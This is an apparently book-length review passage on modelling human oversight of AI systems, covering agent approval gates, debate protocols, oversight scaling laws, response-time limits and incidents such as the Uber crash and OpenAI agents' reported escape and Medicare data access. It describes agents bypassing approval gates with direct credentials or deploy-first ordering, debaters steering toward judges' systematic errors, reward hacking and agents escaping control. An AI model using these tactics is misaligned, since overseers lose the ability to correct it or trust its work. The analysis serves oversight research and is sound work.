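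Feng and colleagues call their operator data "fictional", though they chose numbers to match general trends in human factors research. A more basic limitation is that their operator always recognises a bad image. Her errors cause delays but never lead her to accept an image that misses the target. The model therefore assumes that she judges results perfectly, although judging results is most of an overseer's job.

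Feng and colleagues also tried a version that assigns no probabilities to the operator's choice of road and looks for the plan that does best whatever she chooses. They had to assume that she sometimes leaves the choice to the aircraft, because otherwise she could send it round the same loop forever. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) fits its human model to commands that a person gave in a simulation, so it needs neither invented probabilities nor a worst-case operator.

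### Checking AI agents

A few variables were enough to describe the radiation machine, but a coding agent built on a large language model cannot be described so compactly, because its next action depends on billions of learned numbers and on everything in its prompt. Modellers can instead describe only the software around the language model and treat every option that this software offers as possible.

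*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for four popular frameworks for building agents. It turns an agent's workflow into a graph, with nodes for calls to the language model, tools and human approval. To check an approval rule, it can remove the human nodes and test whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. The basic structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes. Ten of the 18 test workflows had no human node, but Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves to include typical defects, and some of the ten arguably didn't need one.

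In this model the overseer is only a node, and any path through it counts as reviewed. Both unsafe versions of the approval gate would pass if the skipped reading or the time-out happens inside the human node. Turan makes the same criticism of approval gates in general. A modeller could replace the node with a task model and generate errors in it, as Bolton and colleagues did for the radiation machine.

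The rules can also be wrong. One of Xavier and colleagues' example policies is meant to ensure that somebody approves each deployment of new software, but it requires an approval to follow the deployment, so an agent that deploys first and asks afterwards would satisfy it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider specification the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models that translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 25% to 34% of the time.

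Dantas and colleagues also describe an experiment that blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is similar to the agent that empties a folder by overwriting its files, and so never has to ask. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty, so these figures may change a great deal.

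Other researchers use theorem proving, in which a program checks a logical proof instead of searching states. *Lean4Agent* (2026) takes this approach partly because temporal logic, the usual language for safety properties, can't express properties that depend on data. Its guarantees for a workflow hold under stated assumptions. If the workflow includes an approval step, those assumptions would have to cover how the reviewer behaves.

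A correct model helps only if the real approval gate works the same way. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that approval often happens in a separate system, so the software running the workflow can't require an answer on every path to an action. The paper's design enforces the person's decision at the moment the action takes effect. In its main example, an agent merging code into a project can bypass the gate if it holds a credential that lets it call the merge function directly, whatever the workflow graph shows.

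*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing the running gate by deliberately causing the failures it is meant to handle. The tester checks whether the reviewer receives the evidence she needs, whether a rejection blocks every path, and whether a changed action requires new approval. The author's own approval queue failed this test. A gate is called fail-open if it stops blocking actions when something goes wrong, for example by treating a time-out as approval.

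## Human judges in debate and other scalable oversight methods

The engineer at the approval gate can tell a needed folder from a junk one by reading the request, but she can't judge 40,000 lines of new billing software that way. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't check directly. The UK AI Security Institute describes it as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

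One such method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the billing software. A proposer system writes the code, and a critic system looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The proposer defends it by citing the manual of a software library, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The engineer now only has to look up a version number.

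Developers would use the judge's verdicts mainly for training, by rewarding whichever system wins. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, both systems should learn to be honest. A wrong verdict does more damage here than a wrong decision at the approval gate, because it rewards a system for the argument that misled the judge.

### A fixed number of human judgements

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat the person as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. Suppose a patient enough person could check a solution by following a written argument of T steps, some of which need human judgement. In the simplest version of the debate, the proposer writes out all T steps, the critic names one as mistaken, and the person checks only that step.

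They prove that the honest side always wins under this rule, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side's computation grows only slightly faster than T. The person answers a constant number of questions, so a million-step argument needs no more of her judgements than a hundred-step one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies a related quantity, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

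The theorem defines the right answer as the one that the complete check would give, using the judge's own answers at every step, so it doesn't compare her verdict with the truth. If she wrongly believes that the company backs up every folder at night, the complete check would include that belief, and a debate that reproduces it counts as a success.

In a second version, people's answers can vary at random. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the proposer excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters vote on the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of votes depends on K, the maximum number of percentage points by which the chance of a final "yes" can change when people's chance of saying "yes" at each step changes by one point.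 The number doesn't increase with the length of the argument, but even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million votes on the disputed step. With a tighter analysis, far fewer votes might be enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and that random variation accounts for only part of the error. They leave open whether debate still works if the oracle is wrong on a limited number of arbitrary questions or on a randomly selected set.

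### Steering towards a judge's mistakes

Suppose that a debate can end on any of 100 final questions, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being one that the judge always gets wrong. If the final question is random, she fails 1% of the time. If the dishonest side can choose the question and knows her weaknesses, it needs only one wrong answer among the 100. The chance that there is at least one is

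1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Possible final questions | Failure on a random question | Failure if the dishonest side chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | More than 99.9% |

To get the middle row back down to 1%, the judge would have to be wrong on only about one question in 10,000.

The dishonest side can exploit the judge's errors in either role. A dishonest proposer can build its argument so that the false step is one the judge will accept, such as "the nightly backup covers this folder". A dishonest critic can search a sound argument for a step the judge will wrongly reject. A longer argument gives this critic more steps to choose from, and because the judge checks only one of them, no later judgement can correct her mistake.

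In debate, systematic errors by the judge matter much more than the average error rate. For example, two engineers acting as judges might each be right 99% of the time. The first errs on a random 1% of questions, so a dishonest debater wins 1% of the time whatever it asks her. The second is always wrong about backups and always right about everything else, so a dishonest debater wins every time it can steer the dispute to backups.

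The 63% figure assumes that the dishonest side can reach every question and predict every answer. An honest opponent can also steer the debate. If a false argument needs five false steps, the opponent can point to the one the judge is most likely to recognise as false. But debaters can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without setting out to find them, because training rewards any argument that wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training through debate can reduce reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) compared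 with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. Debate may therefore reduce reward hacking but still leave the judge open to exploitation.

### Juries

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same argument about steering in a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, and suggests juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Suppose three judges vote on the final question, and each is always wrong on 1% of questions. If the judges' weaknesses are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of questions, and a debater that can choose among 100 questions has only a 3% chance of finding one that the majority gets wrong. If all three judges have the same weaknesses, the debater's chance is still 63%.

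Voudouris warns that a jury can also amplify shared errors. On a question that 60% of people get wrong, a random jury of three reaches the wrong verdict 65% of the time and a jury of seven 71% of the time.

AI judges seem to share many of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of copies of one model. On one benchmark, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. At a correlation of 0.95, the average of seven votes is barely more reliable than a single vote. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. These figures don't measure how strongly human jurors' errors correlate.

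### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the proposer to write out everything. For the billing software, that would mean documentation that already answers every plausible criticism. Recursive debate avoids this work. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims, the critic picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining subclaim.

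But a dishonest proposer can split an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. The critic may know that at least one is false but be unable to work out which, and it loses because it has to name one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose unplanned in experiments in 2020.

Their answer, first published in June 2025, is prover-estimator debate, in which the critic estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the flaw. The proposer then picks a subclaim and asserts that the critic's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the proposer has hidden a flaw that neither side can locate, the critic can give many subclaims low probabilities, and the proposer can't reliably show that any particular estimate is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues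 prove that an honest critic can win on average against a dishonest proposer with a comparable amount of computation.

Low estimates can also defeat an honest proposer. Suppose a claim is true only if all 100 of its independent subclaims are true. If the critic rates each subclaim at 99%, the claim has a probability of only 37%, and the proposer would have to win a dispute over a single percentage point. The protocol therefore guarantees success only to an honest proposer with a stable argument, meaning that very small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change its conclusion. An argument that needs most of its many overlapping tests to pass is more stable than one that needs every step to be true.

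If the proposer can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this false alarm because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The protocol needs stability to be useful, but the honest critic's guarantee holds without it. Their 2026 version corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

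The guarantee applies only on average over many questions, so some individual answers may be wrong. Another weakness is that the critic's winning strategy depends on the proposer's, so training has to keep adapting one to the other.

### Limits on how sensitive an argument can be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. The critic then either wins the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, or picks a subclaim to pursue.

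For example, the two sides agree that a claim holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The proposer marks 66 papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is actually false, at least 17 of those marks must be wrong, so a critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one. If the proposer had marked only 50 papers, a single wrong mark could reverse the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the claim is false, the critic's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ.

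With d rounds of splitting, the critic's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give the critic a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

The guarantee holds for each individual question, and the honest strategy is best for either side whatever its opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given problem if it uses human judgement only as a black box. They conclude that further progress requires assumptions about how human judgement works.

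All three protocols build their guarantees on the oracle's answers:

| Protocol | What the argument has to be like | What the protocol assumes about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | Written out in full | She always gives the same answer to a question, and it counts as correct |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying answers | Written out in full and not too sensitive to small shifts in people's answers | Her answers vary at random, and the debaters can predict how often she says yes |
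| Prover-estimator debate | Stable, if an honest proposer is to win | She always gives the same answer to a question, and it counts as correct |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Sensitivity no higher than a set limit | She always gives the same answer to a question, and it counts as correct |

Stability limits how much the conclusion depends on small errors in the subclaims, but it does not account for errors by the human judge. She still settles the last subclaim, and the proofs take her answer as true. Repeating the debate can make her errors more harmful. Suppose a proposer loses if the judge finds a lie in any of 190 debates, and the judge wrongly rejects a random 1% of true claims. An honest proposer would then lose about 85% of the time. Asking the judge again before accepting a rejection would fix this only if her errors are random.

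### Oversight as a rated contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use experiments instead of an oracle. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and give each player an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating G and the opponent H, the overseer wins with probability

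1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, it wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues model a player's rating in a particular game as a curve that rises with general ability and has a plateau at each end. Below some level of ability, the player is incompetent at the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line until it plays as well as possible, and further ability no longer helps. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models, and found this pattern in a simple counting game.

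They then tested four oversight games:

- Mafia: five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion.
- Debate: a judge reads an argument between two AI systems and chooses a side.
- Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for a hidden malicious function in a program.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

In Debate, more able judges did better on the main set of questions, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more from general ability than the reviewer did. This was because stronger attackers produced working backdoors more often, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

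Engels and colleagues also study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities. Suppose the target is 400 points more able than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to both players' ratings. If overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. Adding an intermediate model raises the chance of success to 24% per step, but the chance that both steps succeed is only 6%. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and two-step oversight succeeds 58% of the time. Extra steps therefore help only if the game favours the overseer.

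With a target 400 points above the first overseer and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate looks far better largely because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

AI models played every overseer in these experiments, including the judge in Debate, so the success rates don't measure how often a person would succeed. Nobody has placed human overseers on these curves, and a person whose ability stays the same may still do better on one day than another. An Elo rating also summarises performance over many games, so it doesn't show whether an overseer's losses are scattered or all come from one weakness that an opponent could learn to exploit.

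### People as judges

Carro and colleagues ran the most recent comparison of human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, so the researchers could see whether it improved their choices.

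The 507 human participants were spread over five versions of the experiment. In one, called consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement, which might be false, and answered the judge's questions.

| What the human judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
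| Read a debate before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That improvement may overstate the benefit of debate, because the group happened to start well below 50%, and people who start with unusually poor guesses tend to improve somewhat by chance. The group apparently had 92 members, judging by the percentages, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy between it and the consultancy group could also be chance. But accuracy rose in every group that read a debate, so a modest real benefit is plausible.

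Confidence helped identify the better verdicts. Among people who had judged a debate on the same question, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, although only 28% of people were that confident. Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into group votes afterwards. When they weighted the votes by confidence, groups improved from 46% to 65%. Discussion between people added nothing to what they had gained from reading the debate.

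When the researchers gave the AI judges no beliefs to adopt, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 (not quite a statistically significant drop), and fell from 72% to 48% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Most of these models still ended up much more accurate than the people, because they already knew many of the answers. So although people gained more from debate, the study doesn't show that they were better judges.

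In other tests, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when it started from a true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% when it started from a false one. This resembles a debate that reinforces a person's prejudice, but the model may just have been following its instructions. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct view more often than they corrected an incorrect one. The opposite happened in mixed panels. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve it.

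Earlier results suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer reading questions, according to Carro and colleagues' review. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate gave AI judges no consistent benefit when the judges had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on topics with checkable answers, where it helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is fairly encouraging for the engineer whose backup information is in another tool, since a critic with access to that tool could tell her what she is missing.

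None of these results measures how well judges resist a debater that has learned the judges' weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe their findings as evidence about average cases, not worst cases, because they assigned fixed statements to their debaters and didn't train them to win.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a worst case in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias in the reader, by making them longer, adding jargon, using fallacies, or repeating early information so that it would stick. They included a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI stand-ins towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it.

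Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the favoured side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, so these judges did little better than guessing.

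Only 30% of people identified which side the researchers had manipulated. Those who did chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognising manipulation may help people resist it. But the researchers asked about manipulation after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. People who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A checklist that directs judges to such evidence might therefore help, though Liu and colleagues haven't tested one, and a debater with access to the checklist could learn to exploit it.

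## Delays, friction and unplanned conditions

The debate proofs treat the judge as an oracle whose answers take no time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to everyday oversight by describing an AI system as an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. The machine follows a fixed program. At certain points it writes a question on a tape, and an oracle, here a person, replaces the question with an answer. In the mathematical definition, the oracle answers instantly.

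### Three ways to consult a person

Chiodo and colleagues call a question a real query if the machine could produce at least two different outputs depending on the answer. The person can also write an emergency-stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output, but stopping doesn't count as a different output. They distinguish three arrangements:

- Trivial monitoring: the machine asks no real queries, so the person can only stop it or let it finish.
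- Endpoint action: the machine asks exactly one real query, and the answer is the final output.
- Involved interaction: the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance.

If the engineer can only approve or refuse a deletion, she is doing trivial monitoring. If the coding agent offers three ways to free up disk space and she picks one, that is an endpoint action. If it asks what she needs to keep, revises its plan and asks again, that is an involved interaction. Trivial monitoring can still matter for safety, as when her refusal saves last year's invoices, because "trivial" describes only her influence on the computation.

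Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential, because the person can contribute more of what she knows and may spot a problem before the final output. But it also makes the system harder to predict and its failures harder to trace to either her answers or the machine's steps.

Chiodo and colleagues also show that computationally equivalent setups can differ greatly in practice. Asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions in a fixed series is computationally much the same as asking one question with 2²⁰ possible answers, but nobody could choose from a list of a million options. They therefore add a list of failures in five groups and advise designers to use it together with the formalism, which does not represent most of these failures.

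| Where the failure arises | Examples | What the oracle formalism can represent |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | Unexpected inputs, outputs or behaviour | Nothing, because the machine always follows its description |
| Process and workflow | Too little power, late notification, too little time to react | Lack of power, as a question whose answer changes nothing |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, a confusing display, poor training | Missing information, because the answer depends only on the question |
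| The person | Bias, fatigue, stress, lack of courage | A fixed bias, but not fatigue, because the same question always gets the same answer |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or expectations | Nothing |

### The time condition

Time is the most important omission for the engineer, whose correct refusal came after ninety seconds when the agent waited only sixty. Oversight can prevent a harm only if

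time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

All of these times start when the problem begins. The time to notice it includes any wait in a queue, and the time to act includes the delay before the action takes effect.

Suppose the harm occurs after 30 minutes and the engineer's total response time has a median of 10 minutes. A modeller who uses only the median will conclude that she is always in time. But response times vary, and a few are usually very long. A common way to represent this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve. If the spread (the standard deviation of that logarithm) is 1, about two-thirds of her responses take between 3.7 and 27 minutes. The chance that she responds within 30 minutes is

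Φ(ln(30/10)/1) = Φ(1.10) ≈ 86%

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. If nobody is available 5% of the time, the chance falls to 0.95 × 86%, or 82%. Oversight then comes too late almost one time in five. Using the mean instead of the median would not have revealed this, because the mean is only 16.5 minutes.

Halving the median response time to 5 minutes would raise the 86% to 96%. Halving the spread to 0.5 would instead raise it to 99%, so getting rid of very slow responses can help more than speeding up the typical one. Neither change helps during the 5% of the time when nobody is there.

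Adding the median times for noticing, deciding and acting can underestimate the median total response time. If each step has a median of 3 minutes 20 seconds and a spread of 1, and the steps vary independently, the total has a median of about 13 minutes instead of 10, because one very slow step is enough to make the whole response slow.

Delays also weaken the case for involved interaction. If the agent needs five answers, each within 30 minutes, and each has an independent 82% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all five do is only 37%. Chiodo and colleagues' formalism doesn't include this effect of delays, because every answer in it is immediate.

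### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The timings in the table come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
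|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she has put her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software tracked the pedestrian from the first detection until the crash, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement and so could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because the designers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

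By contrast, Uber planned the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software checked the hazard during the pause, and Uber relied on the operator to notice it for herself. In effect, Uber assumed an ideal overseer when it designed the car. An operator who waited for the alert had 0.2 seconds to respond, which Chiodo and colleagues describe as roughly human reaction time.

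The NTSB concluded that the operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Chiodo and colleagues include fatigue among the failures in this case, but the NTSB found that fatigue played no part.

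Whether the time condition held therefore depends on when timing starts. A modeller has to decide whether the overseer watches for hazards or waits for an alert, and how often she is watching. This operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. The manufacturer, Volvo, later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the 20 variations its automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but an additional 2.3 seconds of warning would have made the operator's task much more achievable.

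### Thirty minutes at Notre-Dame

The fire detection system at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, which didn't use AI, depended on a person to act on its alarm. According to a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald, the alarm sounded at 6:18 pm on 15 April 2019. The employee at the control panel radioed a guard to check for fire, but the guard went to the wrong building and found nothing. At 6:48, after they had sorted out the mistake, the guard told the employee to call the fire brigade. According to *L'incendie de Notre-Dame de Paris*, a French account from September 2019, the first firefighters arrived at about 7 pm and quickly saw that they could not control the fire in the attic.

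The alarm detected smoke as intended, but the next half-hour was lost to friction. Chiodo and colleagues write that the panel showed only the word "fire" and no location. According to the newspaper's reconstruction, however, the panel gave a zone name that mentioned the attic, the nave and the sacristy, then a long detector code, and only then the words that pointed to the cathedral's roof timbers. The security company insists that its employee passed on the location, while church officials say that he never mentioned the roof timbers. A modeller can't tell from these accounts whether the error was in reading, speaking or listening, but a clearer message would have helped in each case.

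Notre-Dame's fire alarm had no direct connection to the fire brigade, as CFPA Europe's *Delayed alert cost Notre Dame dearly* notes. Chiodo and colleagues say that this is standard in France, to avoid false call-outs. Somebody had to check for a fire first, and even without a mistake the guard needed about six minutes to climb to the attic. Requiring a check made some sense because false alerts were common at the cathedral, according to The Express Tribune's *'We have 30 minutes'* (2019). But a real fire could spread during the check, and the response plan underestimated how fast.

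Failed attempts also added to the delay. The guard searched the wrong building and had to start again. The employee tried his manager, who did not answer at first. A modeller who times only successful checks would record about six minutes and leave out repeated attempts, which cause many of the longest delays.

### Weeks before anyone responds

Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents show delays on a different scale. One was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Antena 3's *Modelele AI „evadate” ale OpenAI au petrecut 4 zile pe internet*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage, dates the activity to 9–13 July and Hugging Face's first public account to 15 July. According to its own technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were the likely source, 11 days after the activity began.

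Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal OpenAI team had noticed related activity by 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In at least one case, a person noticed, but the company did not respond in a way that prevented the later incident. A model that combines noticing and responding in one detection rate would count this case as a success.

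Metz and Stone also report that much of the July activity took place within 13 hours. A daily review could easily have come too late, even if the reviewer recognised every problem immediately.

The other incident began on 18 June, US time, when an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files through Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

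| Delay | Time |
|---|---|
| From the first access to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody at the agency seeing it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the agency's report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 5 days |
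| From the email to the Prime Minister's office learning of the incident | 9 days |

The last three delays overlap, so about 93 days passed between the first access and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI accounted for 84 of those days. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, and the responsible minister admitted the agency could manage this better. But checking every hour would have saved at most a day and a half.

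These reports came too late to prevent the access, but they could still limit further harm, because the agency couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about. A model of such an incident therefore needs at least two deadlines, one for stopping the agent and a later one for stopping others from exploiting the same weakness.

### Searching for unsafe control actions

A modeller can reduce the number of unplanned conditions by searching for them more systematically. Nancy Leveson, of the Knight and Leveson experiment, developed a method for this called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Its users start by listing the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. Finally, they check each command for four ways it could be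 unsafe, which the table shows for the engineer's commands to refuse a request or pause the agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | She doesn't refuse the deletion of the only copy of the invoices |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | She pauses the agent halfway through a database update |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | She refuses after ninety seconds, when the agent has already acted |
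| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The pause expires before she has checked for a backup |

For each entry, the analyst then looks for causes. The late refusal might come from a slow alert, a long queue, a second reviewer who seemed to be dealing with it, or a timeout that somebody chose without checking how long people take. The agent, the alert system and the engineer may all do what the designers expected. This sets STPA apart from methods that start with a component's failure. Uber's alert also worked as designed, and an analyst who asked whether an alert could come too late would have had a direct reason to question the one-second pause, although it is much easier to think of that question after the crash.

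STPA doesn't give probabilities, and its results depend on the analyst's diagram. If the diagram leaves out the other department's drive, the analyst won't ask what happens when "old exports" is a link to that drive. The method therefore helps analysts find more dangerous situations, but not all of them.

### Heavy tails and stress scenarios

A model can also account for unplanned conditions by including their effect on delay without listing their causes. Heavy-tailed distributions make very long delays much more likely than the exponential distribution used in simple queueing models does. The table compares three distributions, each with a median response time of 10 minutes. In the power law, the chance of exceeding a given time is inversely proportional to a fixed power of that time. The power law and the lognormal distribution give the same chance of a response taking more than 30 minutes.

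| Distribution | Longer than 30 minutes | Longer than 8 hours | Longer than 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12.5% | Practically never | Practically never |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 13.6% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 26 million |
| Power law | 13.6% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,200 |

The choice of delay distribution makes little difference for a 30-minute deadline, but it matters a great deal if an unanswered alert does more damage the longer it waits. Ordinary records may not show which distribution is right. Even if the power law is correct, a sample of 100 responses has about a 60% chance of containing no delay over eight hours. A modeller who fits a curve to that sample could easily choose one that makes such delays look impossible.

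In a stress scenario, the modeller instead sets severe conditions and works out whether oversight still functions, without estimating how likely those conditions are. At Notre-Dame, the employee was on his third day, his replacement had not come, and he was working a second shift in a row, none of which is unusual. For the engineer's company, a comparable scenario might be a night when one tired person covers several systems, the median response time rises to 30 minutes and nobody is available 20% of the time. The chance of a response within 30 minutes is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

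Modellers can also work backwards from an unacceptable result. If the employer wants a timely response at least 75% of the time and nobody is available 5% of the time, the median response time can rise from 10 minutes to only about 13.4, so the employer can monitor the median against that limit. A scenario still covers only what someone thought of, but an employer can prepare for a slow response without knowing whether illness, a network fault or a badly worded alert will cause it.

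### Work as imagined and work as done

A modeller also has to know what people currently do. Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel, whose classification of errors Bolton and colleagues used, distinguish work as imagined (the job managers and designers have in mind) from work as done (the job people carry out with the time and tools they have).

Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. A model based on those procedures would have assumed continuous attention and an almost immediate response. But the car's inward-facing camera recorded the operator repeatedly looking away from the road, on a route the operator had driven in self-driving mode 73 times before. An analyst could have sampled such recordings before any crash to estimate how often operators looked away.

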